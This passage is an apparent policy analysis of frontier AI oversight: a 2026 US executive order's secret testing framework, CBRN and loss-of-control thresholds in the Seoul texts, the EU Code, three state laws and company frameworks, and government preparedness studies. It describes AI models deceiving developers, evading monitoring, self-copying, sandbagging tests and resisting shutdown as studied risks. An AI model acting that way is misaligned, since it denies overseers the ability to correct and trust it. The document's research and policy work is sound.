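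The omission drew criticism on the day of the signing. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collected responses from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman, a researcher there, argued that the test for covered models should include CBRN capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research autonomously, warning that the government might otherwise not see these dangers coming. O'Brien wanted the test to apply to models that companies build only for their own use, which are often their most capable.

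The 30-day head start is a reasonable argument for giving only cyber partners early access, but it doesn't justify a cyber-only test. In 30 days, defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers get the same help, while a hospital or vaccine maker can't do much against a new pathogen. Bearman's point is about what the government knows, and officials could look at every covered domain during the review and choose a different response for each.

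### After the August deadline

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the government had met the deadline, but declined to describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said only participating companies would see the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

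Smaller developers complained. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' worry that the government is "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies were involved. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said his agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covered.

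The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on purpose, and a detailed hacking benchmark might teach attackers. Those reasons do not seem to justify hiding the existence of a finding, the number of models reviewed or the rules for choosing partners. By comparison, Australia Group governments publish the volume at which a fermenter needs a licence, and the NNSA classifier came with published scores.

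### Strengths and weaknesses of the arrangement

The best evidence in favor of joint testing is the access it has given government specialists, who have examined unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards. Outside researchers can rarely do this. Some of the work has also led to repairs. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had fixed security flaws that CAISI's testers found in one of its agents. Companies can also deal with a single office instead of handing the same model to half a dozen agencies, and the testers who work with classified information keep control of it.

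A December 2026 case involved no weapons office. Several American developers had told the government about discoveries by their models that weakened some of the cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies assessed the findings with the companies and issued a joint statement on 2 December. They found no immediate and widespread threat but called for faster upgrades. The NSA also sent the operators of national security systems a list of steps to take, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The process was quick because each agency knew its role and the companies chose to disclose. The case doesn't show what would happen if a company preferred to keep a finding quiet.

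That is the main weakness of voluntary access. CNAS warned in 2025 that such arrangements would probably be insufficient as openness became more costly for companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the framework could miss models if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short. Bearman noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

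"Voluntary" may also overstate companies' freedom to refuse. The Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows the government can do this has a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary review, and the title of Conner's article calls the system "de facto" licensing. Such pressure may get officials the models they want to see, but without the published criteria and appeals that a licensing law would normally provide. Political quarrels can also interfere with testing. Also in June, parts of the NSA, which the President had just chosen to judge such models, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

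Funding is also uncertain, because the order relies on money Congress has already provided. The Research Service could not tell who would pay for the new benchmarking. It also found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse on software flaws that the order told it to set up. The Research Service also notes that a government store of sensitive details about many companies' models would attract spies.

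Nobody outside the process can check the NSA's decisions. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, but it would give the government a second opinion without making the benchmark public.

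Joint testing also depends on offices that a president or Congress can reorganize. Biden's memorandum called for DHS to help interpret the results of classified chemical and biological tests, but Congress has since broken up the CWMD Office, which had much of the department's expertise for that work. CAISI has had three names in three years. In spring 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, The Washington Post attributed his removal to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. NNSA's nuclear role, by contrast, has a basis in statute. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give CAISI one too, but Congress had passed none of them by May 2026.

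## How weapons categories entered AI thresholds

Most official conditions for dangerous AI models are public, and nearly all of the public ones name CBRN weapons. Trump's 2026 order instead relies on a secret threshold that measures only hacking. Between May 2024 and July 2026, ministers at an international summit, experts drafting for the European Commission and lawmakers in three American states each included both CBRN weapons and loss of control in a text about frontier models. Naming a risk is only the first of the four steps of uptake, and the two risks fare differently on the later ones.

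### Six official texts

Two of the texts come from the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). A day earlier, 16 companies, including OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had made voluntary promises. AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces them in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

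The third is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code sets out one way to do this, but companies may choose another, as the experts who chaired the drafting explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

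The other three are state laws. California's came first, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) has its text. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with a law that began as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. The three laws are so similar that they are closer to one judgement than three. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it with California's law. The compromise used much of California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two.

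| Text | CBRN wording | Loss-of-control wording | Testable condition | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | Ability or tendency to evade human oversight | None; ministers planned to work on thresholds | Nobody named | More research and talks |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | None | None | Thresholds that each company sets | The company, with advice from governments "as appropriate" | Safeguards; in the extreme, no development or release |
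| EU Code, July 2025 | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering barriers | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Measurable tiers that the developer defines | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Development and release continue only if the developer finds the risk acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Evading the control of the developer or user | A level of harm in the law; capability thresholds that the developer defines | The developer | Published framework, incident reports, fines |
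| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | The developer | As in California, with faster reports and a required filing |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Virtually the same | Virtually the same | The developer, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | As in New York, without the filing |

California's definition combines a list of weapons with a level of damage, which official definitions of WMD had often kept separate. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A poisoning that killed 20 people with a model's help would not meet this threshold. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits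 without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control.

The law also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". This sets a legal baseline for uplift by comparing the model with sources such as libraries and search engines. A developer therefore can't argue that its model is harmless because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

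### How far each risk gets

The Seoul ministers described both weapons and evading oversight as "severe risks", in separate paragraphs. On weapons, they cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540. They had no treaty to cite on evading oversight, and noted the need for "further empirical data". Neither paragraph sets a condition. The ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the next summit, which met in Paris in February 2025 and ended without agreement on any.

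The companies' commitments show the same asymmetry less directly. They name neither risk, but the companies promise thresholds that "align with relevant international agreements" to which their home governments are party. A company can base a threshold for nerve agents on the definitions in a treaty, but it has no such agreement to follow for a model that deceives its operators.

The EU Code treats CBRN and loss of control most evenly. Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, with at least one tier above the model's present level. Developers may use other criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit, but not for these four, so a signatory can't avoid setting tiers for loss of control by arguing that it is too vague to measure. The Code also names abilities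 that could lead to loss of control, such as evading oversight and self-replication, and it requires security measures against a model that might copy itself out or sabotage the company.

Independent experts appointed by the Commission, rather than a weapons agency, led the drafting of the Code. One of the chairs was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years about losing control of AI. The chairs' choices may explain the equal treatment better than the absence of a weapons office does. The drafters' examples of suitable tests include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", so they knew about the secrecy problem that had brought NNSA and Anthropic together.

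The state laws send reports on both risks to the same office in each state, but none of the three offices builds or studies weapons. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois's go to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. These agencies at least know about chemical spills, and the Illinois one took over the state's nuclear safety department in the early 2000s. New York's reports go to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which has experience with banks and insurers. Those companies pay for their own supervision, and the Act likewise makes large AI developers cover the new office's costs. The states therefore adopted the CBRN clause without a CBRN institution to receive the reports, which is hard to explain if the category depends on such institutions.

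California's law requires developers to report loss of control at an earlier stage than CBRN harm. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. A weapons incident qualifies only after it has caused harm, but deception can qualify before anyone is hurt, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The biological misuse that Anthropic described in September 2026, in which nobody is known to have come to harm, would therefore not have required an incident report. Neither would the 11 months in which its contractors' chats ran without biological filters.

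New York shortens the deadline to 72 hours, and so does Illinois, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In California and New York, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, a provision aimed partly at models that evade oversight.

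The government may receive few such reports, because the developer is the first to judge whether a model has deceived it and will not notice a model that deceives well. But the drafters did not find loss of control too strange to write into law, and they set an earlier trigger for reporting it to the government than for reporting weapons risks.

### The companies' own thresholds

The Code and the state laws leave developers to set the thresholds, so the most important conditions are in the companies' own frameworks. The dates below matter because companies revise these frameworks often.

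| Framework | Weapons condition | Nearest condition on loss of control | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons; a separate condition for novel weapons | Enough access and autonomy for high-stakes sabotage; automation of research | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards and published risk reports |
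| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "High": meaningful help to novices in making known biological or chemical threats. "Critical": help to experts with highly dangerous new ones | AI that speeds up or automates AI research | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds severe harm | Reasoning and stealth that could undermine human control | Internal governance bodies | Protection of the model's weights; a safety argument before release |
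| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Significant help to someone seeking a CBRN weapon | Expert-level work without supervision, including AI research | Executive officers or their delegates | Safeguards; a pause if the risk cannot be reduced enough |

People who have to write a test tend to split up the four categories. Anthropic's two weapons conditions cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into a group of subjects for further research, together with sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test) and self-replication. The Seoul ministers had also left out radiological and nuclear weapons. Only NNSA has the answers needed for a test on nuclear weapons, which makes it hard for companies to set a nuclear condition of their own. This goes against a simple institutional account, which would predict the firmest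 company thresholds for nuclear weapons because they have the strongest institution of the four.

Most of the conditions for loss of control are indirect. A company can test whether a model can do a research engineer's work, an ability that would matter if the model escaped supervision, but this test does not show whether the model would try to escape. Google DeepMind's condition is closest to the danger itself because it covers a model's understanding of its own situation and its ability to act undetected, though the company describes its approach there as exploratory.

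In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI compared 12 frameworks with practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power, scoring each on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. The researchers found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", as companies mostly described open research directions. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, because the frameworks concentrate on set categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks.

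These scores rate documents, and a company might do more or less than it has promised. A young industry will also naturally compare poorly with nuclear power. Still, the finding about loss of control is the clearest sign of a gap at the fourth step. A company can switch on existing filters when a model meets a weapons condition, but it has far fewer safeguards ready when a model meets a condition on autonomy or stealth.

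The study's other main criticism is that the frameworks leave companies too much discretion. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as large as pausing development, and several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall together. California's law may unintentionally reward such vagueness, because it fines developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, and precise promises are easier to break. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. The fine is also small, at most 0.2% of revenue even for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

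Illinois tries to address the problem by requiring a yearly independent audit, and is the first state to do so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the auditor will check compliance, so a company that has set a generous threshold and kept to it could pass.

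### The non-expert with a weapon

Governments and AI companies have used similar tests of whether a model makes these weapons more accessible. In Biden's 2023 order, the test was whether a model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts. The EU Code uses "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and the Seoul ministers wrote of meaningful help to non-state actors. OpenAI's threshold refers to novices, and Anthropic's to people with basic technical training.

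The official wording mostly leaves open how to apply the test. Whoever applies it has to define a non-expert, since a biology graduate and a plumber start with very different knowledge, and choose what that person would use without the model. OpenAI's framework sets the comparison at the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots, so the baseline stays the same as AI spreads. None of these documents gives a number for how much help counts.

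The test's assumption that the adversary is a non-state actor comes from counter-terrorism. The older arms-control treaties bind states. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted less than three years after the attacks of September 2001, requires governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and their means of delivery, away from "non-State actors". The Seoul ministers used the terms "non-state actors" and "means of delivery" and cited the resolution by number.

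The method of judging threats comes from a similar source, counter-terrorism, where analysts commonly treat a threat as a combination of intent and capability. Plenty of people have wanted to cause mass death, but the danger has stayed small because very few have had the skill. A tool that supplies that skill would weaken this limit.

Outsiders also brought the concern to the weapons offices. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container of test tubes to a briefing for officials next door to the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if properly assembled, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration showed what a model could tell an expert, but not whether a beginner could have used the same answers. Later trials with volunteers examined that question.

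### Is the lone novice the right person to worry about?

The story about Casagrande opens *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), which argues that his message was interpreted too narrowly. Rebecca Hersman used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They welcome the companies' attention to pandemics but think the field focuses too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pays dangerously little attention to states and organised terrorist groups.

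They also argue that a virus is a poor stand-in for other weapons. Making a nerve agent, an improvised explosive or a germ that does not spread between people involves different technical steps, so a model that fails a test about viruses may still help someone make another weapon. Some companies publish tests on pandemics without detailing whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack. A model can also help someone get around export controls or hide a purchase, which no question about virology would reveal.

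The evidence supports part of this, including the limited expert feedback on chemical weapons that informed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. But the neglect is greater in testing than in the wording of the thresholds. The EU Code refers to "malicious actors" of any kind, and California's law does not specify who receives the expert-level help, so both would cover a state programme. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate conditions for skilled teams working on novel weapons, set at a higher level, which means the companies expect to deal with novices first.

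Hersman and Nelson's most interesting claim is that someone exploring a chemical attack today may be practicing for a biological one. They give no example, but in the best-known case, Aum Shinrikyo tried biological agents first, failed, and then used the chemical agent sarin. The cult still supports their broader point, since a government watching only for biological agents or only for chemical ones would have missed part of its activity.

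There is still a good case for starting with novices. States that want these weapons already have scientists, so a chatbot adds proportionally less to their skills. States could also lose territory and leaders if someone traces an attack to them, while a lone attacker may not care about the consequences. There are also far more novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 unskilled people want to carry out an attack and each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, while ten skilled groups each have a one in ten chance. The novices and the skilled groups would each produce one successful attack on average. If a model raises each novice's chance to one in 100 and doubles each skilled group's, it adds an average of nine successful attacks by novices and one by skilled groups.

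The arithmetic reverses if skilled groups do much greater damage. If one of their attacks killed 100 times as many people, the single extra attack would outweigh the other nine. Nobody has good figures for any of these quantities, and the history is ambiguous. The FBI concluded that an Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and Aum had trained scientists among its members. These cases may show that experts are the main danger, or that lack of skill has so far kept everyone else out. If the second reading is right, AI might lower a barrier that has been preventing attacks by non-experts.

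A more practical reason for the focus on novices is that researchers can measure how much AI helps student volunteers, but they cannot run the same test on a hostile state's weapons programme. Hersman and Nelson want governments and companies to pool classified intelligence and user data through staff with security clearances on both sides. The nearest existing example is NNSA's work with Anthropic, which covers nuclear weapons, the category in which a lone novice would make the least progress.

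### Thresholds that developers have treated as reached

Three large developers have acted on a chemical or biological threshold, each for the first time in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it called AI Safety Level 3, the safeguards it had promised for models that could give people with basic training significant help with weapons work. Its policy called for these safeguards because the company could no longer rule out that the model was that capable, though it had not concluded that it was. Anthropic added filters that check conversations for weapons work in real time, and it made the model's weights harder to steal, partly by limiting how fast data can leave its systems.

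OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse and carry out tasks. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August it applied the same classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5. The safeguards included automated monitoring of answers and account suspensions, and OpenAI planned a separate way for vetted life-science researchers to get fuller answers. Google announced the same month that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN, which Google sets below the threshold itself, and added precautions.

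Treating a threshold as reached before danger is demonstrated reverses the usual burden of proof. A developer that had to demonstrate danger before acting could wait for years, since the only conclusive demonstration is an attack. The precaution was also easy to accept, because in each case the product still went on sale, with filters that most customers would never notice. Biological thresholds were probably the first to have consequences partly because a company could act on them to protect itself and still sell the model.

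The higher conditions have so far had no such effect, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not meet its condition for novel weapons. A gap in the filters on contractors' platforms opened in the same month that Anthropic switched on Level 3, the lower response.

### Has a government ever stopped a training run?

Governments have required paperwork and, through the EU's rules, safeguards, but on the public record none has made a developer halt training because a model met a CBRN condition. None of the six texts gives an official the power to order a halt, and neither did Biden's 2023 order or Trump's 2026 order.

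The EU Code has the strongest wording. Signatories "will only proceed with the development" of a model, its sale or its use if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This commitment covers training and applies equally to loss of control and weapons. But the developer writes the criteria, decides whether the model meets them, and reports its reasons to the AI Office. The Code also has "trigger points", set by measures such as time or training computation, at which the company must run quick tests. Whether to stop is a separate decision. The AI Act itself lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal and recall apply to products already on the market.

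The Seoul commitments contain a similar promise. The UK government announced that the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise is voluntary, and at least one company has since weakened its own version. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

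New York forbids a large developer to develop a frontier model in the state only if the developer fails to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The RAISE Act as lawmakers first passed it barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act repealed that text.

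California went through the same process a year earlier. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the milder successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, including during training, and to state in advance when they would use it, though developers would have chosen those conditions themselves. In both states, the negotiations left the list of weapons in place but removed the prohibitions. SB 53 also added "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" to the list, so the definition came to include loss of control as the penalties shrank.

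A mandatory stop would need a judge outside the company, a test result that both sides accept and an answer to the objection that foreign rivals will carry on. Government weapons offices can act as the judge on nuclear questions and provide part of the test for the other weapons categories, but they have no experience of halting a private company's research on a general-purpose product. The closest a government has come to imposing such a stop is the American administration's 2026 demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model. The concern was hacking, the model had already finished training, and no published threshold had been crossed.

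## Loss of control: who in government was responsible

Ministers, state lawmakers and the drafters of the EU's code all wrote loss of control into texts that also covered CBRN weapons, but no department already worked on the subject. American officials knew that the FBI would lead the response to a stolen canister of nerve agent and that the Army had the chemists, but they had no obvious office to call about an AI system running where its developer could not reach it.

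### Why the risk fitted no department

Weapons officials usually start by assuming that someone means harm, but when an AI system slips out of control, there may be no such person. The developer wanted the system to behave. The developer's engineers would be obvious suspects in a poisoning case, but here they are the people whose help the government needs most.

There is also no physical material to detect, because a model that copies itself to another computer travels as ordinary data. Planners also had no past attacks to learn from. Emergency services learned what to rehearse from the Tokyo sarin attack and the anthrax letters, but before 2026 the evidence about AI systems escaping control came mostly from laboratory tests and theory.

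Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared definitions of loss of control in laws, research papers and expert statements and found no consensus. Gladstone AI, the firm that the State Department had hired, reserves the term for a system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The definition in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 covers a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. An office using the senators' definition, read literally, would receive reports of misbehaving software every day, while one using Gladstone's would have nothing to do until it was too late to intervene.

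The experts also disagree about whether loss of control requires a system more intelligent than humans, and about whether people could regain control. The EU's code leaves recovery possible, while the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments, describes a loss of control with no clear way to regain it.

Stix and colleagues looked for a definition of "loss of control" to borrow and found that several agencies already use the phrase for things other than AI. Aviation regulators use it for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path, and road safety officials use it for a car that swerves off its driver's course. In nuclear work it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source, and in defence it can mean an enemy taking over a weapon. An official who searched the government's files for the phrase would find many offices, but they would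 mostly deal with aircraft, cars and radioactive material.

The likelihood of loss of control is as disputed as its definition. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

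They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence had serious flaws. The rating was a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Deception had the broadest support. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results, and no study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

The researchers warn regulators against taking resources from risks with firmer evidence, and a sceptical budget official could read the review's findings as a reason to wait. But the researchers also think the evidence on the most dangerous properties may never improve much, because no responsible researcher would let a model escape to test whether anyone could stop it. Biological uplift can be measured safely with volunteers, so a government that demanded equally good evidence for both dangers would always rank loss of control second. The review covers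 only systems available by mid-2025, so it leaves out the incidents of 2026.

### Three grades of lost control

Stix and colleagues tried to make the term usable by splitting it into three grades, which they call deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used economic damage as a stand-in for measurements they did not have, then drew rough boundaries between the grades. The lowest boundary comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use a level of economic damage to identify events of national importance.

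A responsible agency would have to do something different for each grade. The table's first two columns follow Apollo's scheme, and the other two compare it with the American government in 2026.

| Grade | What happens | What an agency would need | Nearest American bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain, below the level of a national event | Incident reports, investigators, a way to make the developer fix the fault | FBI for a break-in, Federal Trade Commission for a careless company |
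| Bounded | Great damage, hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | Early warning, a rehearsed plan, authority over the computers on which the system runs | CISA for networks, FEMA for the aftermath, nobody for the AI system itself |
| Strict | Maximally severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Power to act during development, since no response is possible afterwards | None |

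An agency can handle deviations much as air accident investigators handle near misses, by learning from them after they happen. Strict loss of control leaves no chance to learn, so an agency responsible for preventing it would have to interfere with companies before anything had gone wrong, on evidence that Uuk and colleagues consider weak.

The scheme's three grades cover events that are mild and brief, severe but containable, and severe and permanent. They leave out events that are mild but persistent, and this gap matters for assigning responsibility. A model that secretly kept a copy of itself running on rented computers might cause almost no economic damage for months, and so barely register on Apollo's scale, but an agency trying to prevent the worst outcome would want to hear about it at once. Stix and colleagues also exclude the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is too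 uncertain to place on the graph. They say their boundaries are meant to aid discussion and are not exact limits.

Their practical advice suggests a way to divide the work among existing departments. Because nobody yet understands well how a system's abilities and tendencies would lead to loss of control, they recommend managing where people use it, what it can reach, and what it may do without permission. An energy regulator wouldn't need a theory of machine deception to forbid a grid operator from letting an AI system open circuit breakers unsupervised.

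Stix and colleagues give critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as examples of high-stakes settings. American departments already supervised the first two, but none had a comparable role in AI research, which takes place inside the developers' companies.

### What the preparedness studies found

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared loss of control with two threats that existing institutions were already responsible for. They examined how well the federal government could cope with an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, worked out how officials might detect and respond to it, and looked for gaps.

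In the story about loss of control, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold, and the company lets it automate much of its own development because it fears a less careful rival will do the same. Tests show the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, and the evaluators do not think they could tell if it were already lying. Some officials know AI progress might suddenly accelerate, but they rank the danger below China and the misuse of AI by people. Worried employees might have warned the government, but they do not know whom to contact.

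To address such failures, Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and government auditors stationed inside companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. They also called for emergency drills, a dedicated unit for AI emergencies and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. They noted that the National Preparedness Report, the government's regular assessment of how ready the country is for disasters, did not include AI risks.

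They could point to the White House pandemic office for biological threats, which it already had the job of detecting, planning for and keeping the President informed about. But for interviews with AI developers, they could only suggest "a government agency", such as the AI Safety Institute or CISA.

The scenarios are invented and depend on assumptions that many researchers dispute, including that AI systems may acquire goals their developers did not intend. Wasil and colleagues argue that planning requires only a plausible threat. Governments plan on the same basis for a terrorist attack with smallpox, although none has happened. With smallpox, however, everyone agrees that the disease is deadly and contagious, so planners argue only about whether somebody could obtain and release it.

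RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments had no shared framework for analysing such incidents and that experts did not agree on which abilities or warning signs to watch for. Companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and nobody had set a clear threshold for when an incident should prompt an emergency response. Detection depended largely on the developers' own tests, with little independent checking, and a model might behave differently when tested. Firewalls and malware detection would still be essential, but they might fail against a system that had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

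Emergency managers have little trouble recognising a nerve agent emergency, because people collapse. When an AI system evades its overseers, the evidence may be an ambiguous log entry, and someone has to decide whether it shows a software fault or the start of something worse. Somani and colleagues wanted governments to agree first on a definition of loss of control and to consider requiring developers to report risks and incidents. They left escalation procedures and containment largely to the developers.

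RAND also ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis, and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Their recommendations depended on whom they blamed, and the responses they favoured for China, terrorists and a rogue AI were incompatible with one another.

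Both the right response to an attack and the choice of department to lead it depend on who launched it. If China did, the President might retaliate. If a runaway AI system did, China might be another victim and its help might be necessary, so retaliation would make matters worse. The Pentagon plans for war with states and the FBI pursues terrorists, but neither has a long-established plan for a program that nobody directs.

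Many participants thought that existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was a rogue AI. They were pessimistic partly because the exercise was designed so that the attack had already spread widely by the time the committee met. Their request for a plan written before the crisis is stronger evidence, because it came from their own confusion over who was to blame.

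The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, tried to provide the missing alarm. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed a method that intelligence agencies call indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the behaviour that would signal a coming threat, then watch for documented cases. Steven Kelly had worked for the FBI and on the staff of the National Security Council. The three listed seven signs, including scheming, resistance to being shut down and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and reported that examples of all seven had already appeared in experiments, research or real use. They then defined warning levels from 0 to 5:

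- At level 0, AI systems operate normally and nobody has observed any of the signs.
- At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
- At level 2, isolated incidents occur in products that people use, or several studies point to the same sign.
- At level 3, similar incidents recur across different products or uses.
- Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several signs in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm.
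- At level 5, control has failed, corrective measures don't work, and there are few ways to contain large-scale harm.

The lower levels depend on whether an incident happens in a test or in a product. An agent that breaks out of a test and damages other people's computers would belong to level 1 by its origin but to a higher level by its effect. An intelligence warning normally goes to a commander or a president who can move forces, but nobody had decided who in government would receive a level 4 warning about an AI system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues left concrete measures for later publications.

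Their institute had run two tabletop exercises to test a suspicion that policymakers knew much less about loss of control than researchers did, and the exercises confirmed it. This lack of knowledge probably explains some of the missing plans, since officials seldom ask for responsibility for a danger they know little about.

### Partial exceptions

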